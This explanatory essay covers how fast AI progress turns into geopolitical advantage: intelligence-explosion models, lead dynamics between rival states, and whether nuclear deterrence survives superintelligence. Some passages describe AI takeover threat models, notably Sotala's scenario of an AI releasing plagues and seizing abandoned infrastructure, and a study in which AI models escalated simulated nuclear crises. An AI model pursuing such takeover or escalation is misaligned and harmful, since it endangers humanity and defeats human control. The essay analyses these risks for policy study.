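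The two surveys can't settle the matter, partly because doctors aren't the users who matter most. The AI Futures Project says its scenario needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies are lightly regulated, good at using AI and already using it on their own research. This seems to be the best point in the reply, because an intelligence explosion inside a company wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or anyone else to reorganize. The group admits that factories would be slower to change.

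The group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades because they needed far more examples. Future systems may need fewer. This is a fair reason not to assume that all AI will develop as slowly as self-driving cars did, but it doesn't address delays such as the time a drug trial takes. The group also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take over AI research gradually, without a single breakthrough. But it expects the change to be extremely fast, and compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

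Narayanan and Kapoor answered that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve self-improvement.

On superintelligence, the group cites a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is not well defined either, since a long thin snake might count as bigger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger than both. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The group also sees no reason why human ability should be the limit. In 1980, someone trying to identify the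 best possible forecasters would have named professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found amateurs who beat them.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point. They had said that human ability grows with people's tools, including AI, not that it is fixed, so better AI would improve the performance of people as well as machines. That holds as long as people working with AI do better than AI alone. In chess they no longer do, and the two sides disagree about how many other tasks will turn out like chess.

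The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. In November 2025 both teams signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that their view would have failed if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They did not expect this, because they thought such a system would have to learn from long contact with the real world, not just in a laboratory. They expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

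### The position in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* as they launched a research organization in November. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still hold that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve.

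Kapoor and colleagues distinguish their position from two others. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Other people want to protect existing institutions and professions from AI. The first group expects AI to cure most diseases soon, while the second replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but they ask whether regulators could speed them up, for instance by allowing some testing in computer simulations. Their original essay mainly predicted slow adoption and mentioned towards its end that governments could change it. They now give that possibility more weight.

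The original argument had allowed for fast progress, so expecting it was a small concession. The bigger change concerns self-improvement. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave the subject a paragraph. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In a Substack note that year, he wrote that "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without enough points for people to step in, could upset the balance that keeps humans in control. He suggested regulating it directly. Measuring progress towards self-improvement is now the first item on the new organization's research agenda.

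Narayanan now accepts that a faster research loop in the laboratory could be a special danger, at least for control. This is hard to reconcile with the original claim that the argument would hold however much methods sped up. If people can always withhold power from a capable AI, a faster loop shouldn't pose a special danger. He has not made the same concession about the economy, and still says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

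Narayanan and his colleagues also think the evidence so far supports their view. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan adds that although AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, they still need their programmers and release software only moderately faster. This evidence comes from the systems of 2026, and he says agents might soon overcome their present limits in research.

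### The atomic bomb and the stealth bomber

American officials often compare AI with nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AGI will be the opposite of the bomb. Nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and the bomb affected a war at once, whereas they expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate impact.

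Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and later joined the *AI 2027* team, used a similar contrast to argue about the AI race. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. When the United States invented the atomic bomb, its enemies had only conventional bombs. Unless AI reached a threshold beyond which it improved itself without limit, Alexander thought it was more like the stealth bomber, which left other countries with planes that were only slightly worse.

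He then challenged people who call AI an ordinary technology but insist that America must win the race. If there is no threshold, coming second does little harm, so a country can slow down for safety and copy whatever it missed. If there is one, safety matters enormously, because the makers of an AI that became godlike overnight would have no chance to fix its faults. He concluded that racing while ignoring alignment makes sense in neither case.

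Some people did hold the opposing view. The National Institute for Public Policy says the United States has publicly committed to winning what it calls an economic and technological race. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

The threshold half of the dilemma depends on a very sudden jump. Alexander wrote that everyone he knew who believed in fast takeoffs was a "doomer", but Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion and wants America to win it. An explosion that took a year would leave some time for testing, though probably not enough. Alexander also doubted that it would matter much who controlled a well-behaved superintelligence. He reasoned that there would be plenty for everyone and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put people in camps. Aschenbrenner fears that such a ruler would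 mean a permanent dictatorship. Alexander admits that his optimism requires a ruler who isn't cruel, and relying on one person's character in this way is a big risk.

### Racing without a threshold

The other half of the argument is that, without a threshold, a two-year gap means only a somewhat worse AI. This is true only if progress is fairly slow as well as smooth. If progress follows the AI Futures Project's steep but continuous curve, a two-year gap might be as large as the one between a biplane and a stealth bomber.

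Ramez Naam, a futurist, doubts that the curve will be so steep. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a weaker loop, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and the process fades unless people keep adding chips and effort. Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, remarked that the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way. AI could therefore still improve very fast without a self-sustaining loop.

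Smooth progress in AI can also produce all-or-nothing results. The atomic bomb came out of years of steady work in physics. Alexander makes a possible exception for the period when British codebreaking machines cracked Germany's Enigma cipher, which is a problem for his argument. Calculating machines improved step by step, but a message was of little use until somebody could read it in time. Similarly, sensors that located nine of ten submarines would not allow a disarming strike, but slightly better ones might. If such a threshold fell between the leader's AI and the follower's, a small gap would matter a great deal.

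Advantages might also accumulate. If China stayed two years behind for twenty years, American companies would always have the better product to sell and could spend the profits on more chips. The American army would get each improvement first. If each gain made the next one easier, the gap would widen and could lead to dominance. Otherwise, China would remain two years behind, which might have little effect on it. Alexander answers that the follower can steal the technology and catch up, but this works only while theft remains possible and the follower has enough chips.

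If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, countries would accumulate power mostly by adopting AI. A country could gain a great deal of power without having the best model. Holding back a new model for six months of safety tests would set it back little, while failing to train its engineers or modernize its electricity grid might set it back a lot. So a race could matter even without a threshold, but it would mostly be a race to adopt AI, which is not the race politicians usually talk about.

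War is the hardest case for Alexander's argument. He concedes that AI might "tip the balance of a badly timed war". This concedes more than he suggests, because governments can't always choose when a war starts, and a country that expected to catch up in 2030 could still lose a war in 2028. He replies, in effect, that countries regularly compete over fighter jets and tanks, but nobody treats car policy as a race with China to build better tanks. The AI Futures Project, with Alexander on its team, later pointed out that America's most advanced AI comes from companies like OpenAI and Google rather than arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. A rule that slowed the AI companies down could therefore slow the military too.

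Someone can therefore call AI ordinary and still want to win, just as a government might want to lead in shipbuilding or computer chips. They might also reject delay because they probably think the danger of losing control is tiny, and may prefer even a small commercial advantage to protection against it. But they can't easily call any delay unacceptable, because they would need to explain what a rival could do with a six-month lead in AI that it couldn't do with a slightly better bomber.

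## Models of how the pace of progress affects a lead

The value of a six-month lead in AI depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and a follower reaches each level L months after the leader did. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

because L/D is the number of doublings that fit into the lag.

If the follower is 6.5 months behind and capability doubles every seven months, both within the range that researchers have estimated for recent years, the leader's AI is about 1.9 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research became ten times faster, so that capability doubled every 0.7 months, and the follower stayed 6.5 months behind, the leader's AI would be about 620 times as capable, because the lag would contain more than nine doublings instead of slightly less than one.

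But it is a big assumption that the follower would stay 6.5 months behind. If the follower also did everything ten times faster, the lag would fall to 0.65 months, or about 20 days, and the factor would be 1.9 again. The same speed-up could therefore multiply the leader's advantage more than 300 times or leave it unchanged, depending on whether copying speeds up as much as research does.

AI might speed up only part of the work of catching up. If five months of the lag are spent on research that AI can make ten times faster, and the other six weeks on installing chips, which takes as long as before, the lag falls to two months and the factor rises to about seven.

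Capability also has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what being 620 times ahead would mean. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates the problem with chess, where each player can be given a strength such that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of the first beating the second. Ignoring draws, a player who is 1.9 times as strong wins about 65 percent of games, and one who is 620 times as strong loses about one game in 620. Ordinary chess ratings are the logarithm of this strength, so exponential growth in strength appears as a steady rise in rating. Nobody has a scale like this for military power, so the factor can be used to compare scenarios but not to predict who would win a war.

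### Whether copying keeps up

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a lead of between four months and three years could bring dominance even in a slow takeoff. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had made a big mistake by treating a lead in secret discoveries as if it were a lead in time. When everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many secrets.

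The secretive leader in the earlier example gains the use of 57 discoveries a year, while each of its nine rivals gains 50. If it is a year ahead, it is therefore 50 discoveries ahead. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the leader gains another 570 discoveries over the next year and each rival gains 500. The lead more than doubles to 120 discoveries, but a rival can now make that many in less than three months, so the leader is no longer a full year ahead. By Kokotajlo's own reckoning, dominance at that speed would require a lead of about three years.

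Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps everything secret, and it corresponds to the factor of 620. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from published discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

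He concluded that the corrected argument leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because dominance becomes unlikely when many projects share in the progress. But he still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage to dominate. Christiano, his critic, had also agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. This exception matters for great-power rivalry because a government that pooled its leading labs' secrets would control a much larger share of the world's research than any one company does.

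It is also unclear how well spying can keep up with research. Kokotajlo notes that Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He thinks an AI company would leak less than a whole economy, and he expects spying to speed up less than research. He therefore considers dominance more likely than in earlier periods of accelerating technology, but he isn't sure that secrecy could make up for the automatic shrinking of the lead.

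AI that builds AI might make catching up cheaper. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives a hypothetical in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. Commenters pointed out that the leader would probably use its best models internally and release weaker ones, though somebody might steal the best ones.

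This suggests that the lag depends partly on what the leader chooses to sell. A follower speeds up along with the leader if it can rent the leader's best AI researcher, but not if it has to wait for a weaker public version. A follower that stole the system would not need to rent it, provided it had enough chips to run it.

### When progress speeds itself up

In an intelligence explosion the doubling time would itself keep falling. Ord explains the equation that economists usually use to model this:

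dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k is a constant, and r is how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. The claim is only that the equation might fit well for a while before something stops the growth.

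Most recent models treat A as efficiency, meaning how much research a given stock of chips can do. Doubling it is like doubling the number of AI researchers. But researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, so doubling efficiency might raise research output by only 50 percent. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so each doubling takes more research than the last. In this example, progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than 50 percent more research, and slows down if it takes more.

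*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews estimates of these returns and concludes that they may be high enough for an explosion in software alone, but that the data are inconclusive. In surveys it cites, AI researchers gave a median chance of 20 percent that explosive growth would follow within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, puts the chance of an explosion in software alone at about 50 percent, but with no two-year limit. Estimates for software alone assume a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on chips for experiments, or on data for training, may slow software progress.

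Ord points out that the usual equation leaves out the time an AI needs to build its successor, which he calls the generation time. If this can never fall below some minimum, say a month, capability can't reach infinity by any date, because there would be at most twelve improvements a year, each of them finite, however large.

For growth to reach infinity by a definite date, generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described AI researchers that run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and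 so on, the total time would grow without limit, and growth would not reach infinity by any definite date. The gain from each generation can be small, as long as the gains add up without limit.

Ord thinks generation times would almost certainly reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over from human researchers, then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

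Applied to a follower with a fixed lag of 6.5 months, this would make the leader's advantage rise and then fall. While the doubling time dropped from seven months to 0.7, the factor would climb from 1.9 to 620. During the steady stretch it would stay there. Once the leader levelled off, the follower would keep improving and would reach the same level 6.5 months later. (Ord leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would stop at the same level. If the leader's stopped higher, the follower might never draw level.)

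The leader would therefore have limited time to act. Suppose it needs three months to turn its new AI into a weapon, while the follower gets the same AI 6.5 months after the leader and needs another month to build a defence. The weapon would work for 4.5 months. A weapon that took a year to build would be useless by the time it was ready, even if the AI that designed it had once been 620 times ahead.

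Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion. He also thinks self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. That is right if the rival stays the same number of months behind, but the gap need not widen if the rival can copy faster too.

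A government would find it hard to tell early on what kind of growth it was seeing. Ord gives the example of capability rising by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity, even though it might look as if it were heading there. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### From better AI to a bigger economy

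The same reasoning applies to economic output. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and one adopts a technology that lets it grow by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. After ten years, the first is about ten times larger. But if the follower adopts the technology a year after the leader and then grows just as fast, the leader stays only about 26 percent larger. With a two-year delay, it stays about 59 percent larger. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from assuming that the follower doesn't adopt the technology for ten years.

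A country could also come to produce more than the rest of the world combined if it kept growing faster. A country that began with a quarter of world output and grew at 30 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent would produce half of the total in just under five years and 90 percent in about 14. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), cites Davidson's argument that a difference in growth rates could make one state dominant through economic size alone.

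Sytsma models when a lead of this kind would last. A leading bloc and a following bloc are separated by gaps in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Left alone, the gaps usually close as the follower copies the leader. But a gap in one area can also widen the others. Better AI gets used more, that use generates data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips.

When hardware is plentiful and a lead in quality would fade by itself, the leads in quality and use grow if the product of two feedbacks (the effect of quality on use and the effect of use on quality) is larger than the product of the rates at which the two leads fade. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, both leads fade at a rate of 0.25 a year, for a product of 0.0625. The feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1, for a product of only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In his "flywheel" scenario, the leads fade at 0.2 a year, for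 a product of 0.04, but both feedbacks are 0.9, for a product of 0.81. The leader pulls away without any intelligence explosion, even though neither lead would have lasted without the other.

A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but it protects the leader's position if the leader's extra income lets it add chips faster than the follower can. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the income gap but can't prevent it.

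Sytsma's results show that this could happen, but not how likely it is. He had no data on the two feedbacks, so he let each take any value from 0 to 1. He also let the quality gap either shrink, at a rate of up to 0.3 a year, or grow, at up to 0.5, so in more than 60 percent of his random draws a lead in quality reinforces itself before any other feedback is added. The share of simulations that end in dominance therefore depends a good deal on the ranges he chose.

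The upper limit of 0.5 comes from Forethought's work. Eth and Davidson estimated that automating AI research would speed up software progress three- to sixfold, cutting its doubling time from about six months to one or two. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a lead after the follower had copied what it could. That quarter is a guess, and the two sides disagree about how much would remain. If none did, the upper limit would be zero.

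### When a small lead is enough

The models so far treat the leader's advantage as a single number. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that this is the wrong measure. To take over, an AI would need some offensive capability that beats humanity's defences, not superiority at everything. In his example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to defeat any vaccine programme and is moderately good at logistics and production. It releases a series of plagues, then takes over what people have left behind, using drone factories it bought legally.

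Sotala thinks attackers often have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. A small edge in the right field might then be enough. An AI could win with 1.9 times its opponents' overall capability, but even 620 times could be insufficient if it lacked the one ability it needed.

Sotala's argument is about an AI attacking humanity, and it applies less well to one state attacking another. As he notes, countries avoid using engineered plagues because the disease could easily spread back to them, whereas a machine can't catch it. An attacker that cares about people also has to find less destructive methods, which may take more skill. The attacker must also be able to run things afterwards, so an AI that depended on human power stations would have to keep their operators alive. A government would want a weapon that hits only its enemy, such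 as a cyberattack, and might need a larger lead to get one. Sotala's argument therefore better supports the loss-of-control view, since it shows how gradual progress could end in catastrophe.

### A model in which the lead can only grow

Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, combine the dominance and loss-of-control views in one model, which is a chain of reasoning about strategy with no equations to estimate. They assume that states fail to agree on any way of preventing dangerous AI, and focus on the case where progress is fast enough to automate AI research. They argue that once this happens, everything of strategic importance depends on how good a state's best AI is at improving AI. In their model, the state with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its advantage "can only grow" until it can overpower everyone else.

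Superpowers that understand this will race, with heavy support from their governments. Amadori and colleagues expect one of three outcomes:

- One superpower wins and becomes permanently dominant.
- A superpower that is losing attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, which starts a major war.
- Somebody loses control of a powerful AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power.

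The attack is most likely if progress is predictable or the leader's programme is easy to observe, because the losing side can then see that it is running out of time. Smaller countries have little influence over any of this. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold parts of the chip supply chain, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace them within a few years. The remaining option is what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager", in which a smaller country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the superpower wins the race, avoids both war and loss of control, and then leaves its ally alone.

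This argument depends mostly on the claim that the lead can only grow, which is true only in some senses. If both sides improve at the same steady exponential rate, the absolute difference between their AIs' capabilities keeps growing, but the leader stays the same number of months ahead and the ratio of their capabilities stays the same. That ratio grows if research keeps accelerating and the follower's lag doesn't shrink enough to compensate. It can fall if the follower copies faster or the leader reaches a ceiling first.

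If a lead can shrink, permanent dominance is no longer the natural end of the race, since the leader would have to act before its lead disappeared. A losing state that expects to catch up has much less reason to attack, because it can wait. But war is still a danger. If the lead is likely to peak and then shrink, the follower will fear the peak, and the leader may be tempted to use its advantage while it has one. A government may also attack because it wrongly believes the lead can only grow.

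The risk of losing control hardly depends on the claim, because neither superpower could reduce that risk just by catching up with the other.

Amadori and colleagues are less sure what would happen if AI stopped improving before it could automate research. Their single factor would no longer determine the outcome on its own, and they offer no detailed forecast. They still warn that this weaker AI might make new weapons possible, including some that could end mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

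## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence

Suppose AI made the American economy ten times as large as China's. The United States still could not simply dictate terms to China while China could destroy American cities. AI could therefore transform an economy without letting one great power rule another, and whether it did both would depend largely on how it affected nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib call deterrence, rather than AGI itself, the most important element of the AI race. They argue that if deterrence survives, the winner won't rule the world, but if AI seems about to break it, nuclear states will take great risks to save it, whoever is winning.

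In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues in detail that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence and means his conclusions to hold across the whole range.

### Why a bigger economy need not bring conquest

Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on how its army compared with its enemy's, and so in the long run on its population and industry. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed this because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even a state that is losing a war can do terrible harm to the winner, so its enemies can't safely invade it, however many more tanks, soldiers or warheads they have.

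Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and in an earlier age would have needed a powerful ally to survive. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but it can't safely depose Kim Jong Un and has failed to make him give up his weapons programme. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the same example in November 2025 on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, where he put the combined American and South Korean economies at 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. If a thousandfold advantage isn't enough to make Kim obey, a tenfold one created by AI probably wouldn't make China obey either. The example is imperfect, since North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

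Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side losing on the ground can always raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

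An auction can still end in disaster. Over Taiwan, for example, both sides might care enough to keep bidding.

Deterrence also depends on decision-makers who are afraid of nuclear war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between AI models, including versions of GPT and Claude. The models took 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent backed down after only 25 percent of them. Crossing a nuclear threshold usually led to further escalation. The models had no cities to lose, so this is weak evidence about how presidents would behave, but it is a good reason not to let the models make decisions in a real nuclear crisis.

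### Destroying every weapon at once

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Winter-Levy, lists three ways an attacker could stop a nuclear state from retaliating: destroy all the state's weapons, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever it launches.

To destroy all the weapons, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store, then hit them almost simultaneously. Fearon objects that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. If an attack had 200 targets and an independent 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. At 99 percent per target, the chance would be 87 percent. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because a single unnoticed flaw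 in the sensors might let ten launchers escape, and this makes the odds even harder to work out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, includes a formula for how much an attacker would have to gain before a nuclear first strike was worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

A first strike succeeds if it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. If the cost of the attack itself is small, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success makes sense only if the gain from success is at least as large as the damage from retaliation. At 90 percent, the gain need only be a ninth of the damage, and at 99 percent, a ninety-ninth. So AI could weaken deterrence a great deal without making success certain. But the attacker has to know the chance of success, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate it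 reliably with no real attacks to learn from.

The same paper concludes that deterrence would fail in a race to AGI because it assumes the winner would dominate everyone else so completely that they would have no credible way to retaliate. Fearon disputes that assumption, so the model's result isn't evidence against his view.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy points out that they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that nuclear submarines are quiet enough to collide with one another by accident. AI might detect faint traces of them by combining data from many kinds of sensors. The defender could respond with decoys and jamming, or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and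 Lake Qinghai.

Launchers that travel by road, which Russia and China use, look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting through such data. Even if AI couldn't pinpoint a launcher, it could narrow the search area, which would then take fewer warheads to cover. But countermeasures are cheap. A country can build decoys, hang netting over its roads or drive its launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as its rival's. A lag in AI that would be disastrous in a contest between two AIs might therefore matter much less here.

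### Whether any computer could find everything

Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that locating all of an enemy's nuclear forces may be impossible for any computer, however powerful.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives Geist's two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and can't get one from more reports of equally doubtful quality.

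The other reason comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same sensor readings. If each of 100 objects could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10^30 possible combinations, and each additional object doubles that number. A clever program needn't check them all, but for the hardest problems of this kind, the work still grows faster than anyone can add computers, so the calculation could take far too long to be useful in a war.

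Lin admires the book but notes that this argument applies to the worst possible cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Lin adds that a computer can often find an approximate answer quickly when the exact one is out of reach. These are serious qualifications, but they help an attacker less than they might seem to, because a defender with plenty of decoys will try to create hard cases, and an approximate answer good enough to win a tank battle might still miss a submarine. However, computational complexity doesn't protect a launcher whose position a spy has just reported. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

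Fearon cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon on the limits that physics and computational complexity impose. He adds others. For instance, he doesn't think AGI could forecast whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. He admits that a superintelligence could still do a great deal within such limits. They make it very unlikely that anyone could be certain a disarming strike would succeed, but they don't rule out a good chance of success.

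AI could also make nuclear weapons harder to find. Geist calls systems for large-scale deception "fog-of-war machines", and Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, describes them as combining deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list a similar machine as a threat to deterrence, whereas Geist argues it would help deterrence survive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the two views. Geist's view seems more persuasive for submarines and launchers, because confusion helps the side hiding them more than the side that has to find them all.

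Experience justifies some scepticism about perfect surveillance. Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected it to become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface in the first quarter of the 21st century. That period has ended, and mobile missiles are still hard to find.

### Cutting off the commanders

An attacker that couldn't find the weapons might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system, and the hardest to assess. Hacking might disable early-warning systems or block launch orders. Even delaying those orders could give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

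Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Nuclear states can protect themselves by disconnecting more of their systems from outside networks, or by using codes that exist only on paper. He would be "surprised if there were not clever ways" to secure the remaining radio links. That may be right, but he offers less argument for it than for the survival of submarines.

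Backups make this kind of attack less useful. According to Lalwani, American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain whether to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet Perimeter system, which most accounts say would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff didn't respond. An attacker would have to defeat backups like these too, and couldn't test its malware on the real networks without appearing to start a war.

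Fearon names one AI capability that would defeat his argument, the ability to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do about it, and he adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

A short lead in AI would probably be most dangerous to the command system. Hacking requires no new factories, and a defender may not know which of its systems a rival has entered. However, better AI would also help defenders find and repair their weaknesses.

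### Shooting down what survives

Lalwani explains that a missile defence system has less than half an hour to spot a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Decoys are often cheaper than interceptors, so an attacker can spend less to overwhelm the system than the defender spends to expand it. Winter-Levy says a possible American system would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

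Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that cost would no longer favour the attacker if robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He also points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. That rate is impressive against conventional weapons, but it would have let about three missiles through if all of them had been nuclear.

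Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Fearon notes that a state could smuggle in nuclear weapons or send them by sea, and that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Factories making thousands of interceptors would also be hard to hide, so rivals would have some warning that they needed another way to deliver their weapons.

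The three kinds of attack become more dangerous in combination. Suppose a country had 300 missiles and a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them. A missile defense that stopped 80 percent of the remaining 15 would let three through. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that a successful first strike might start and finish a great-power war within hours.

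Winter-Levy says that most academics think three warheads would be enough to deter an attack, because no political goal is worth losing even a few cities. But American governments have long followed a policy of "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Technical forecasts can't settle this disagreement because it is about politics.

Reducing the damage from retaliation would also affect Fearon's auction. A president who expected to lose two cities might bid higher than one who expected to lose 20, and China might have to give way in a crisis even though it could still retaliate. Fearon accepts that AI could reduce this damage, but he expects the threatened state to respond by strengthening its forces and thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

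### Methods that nobody has thought of

Fearon's argument covers only the threats he can imagine. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence might find an entirely new way to undermine deterrence, such as deactivating every nuclear weapon from a distance. Winter-Levy also concedes that AI may invent methods that are hard to think through now.

Fearon compares arguments like this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is possible and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary. Racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with it either.

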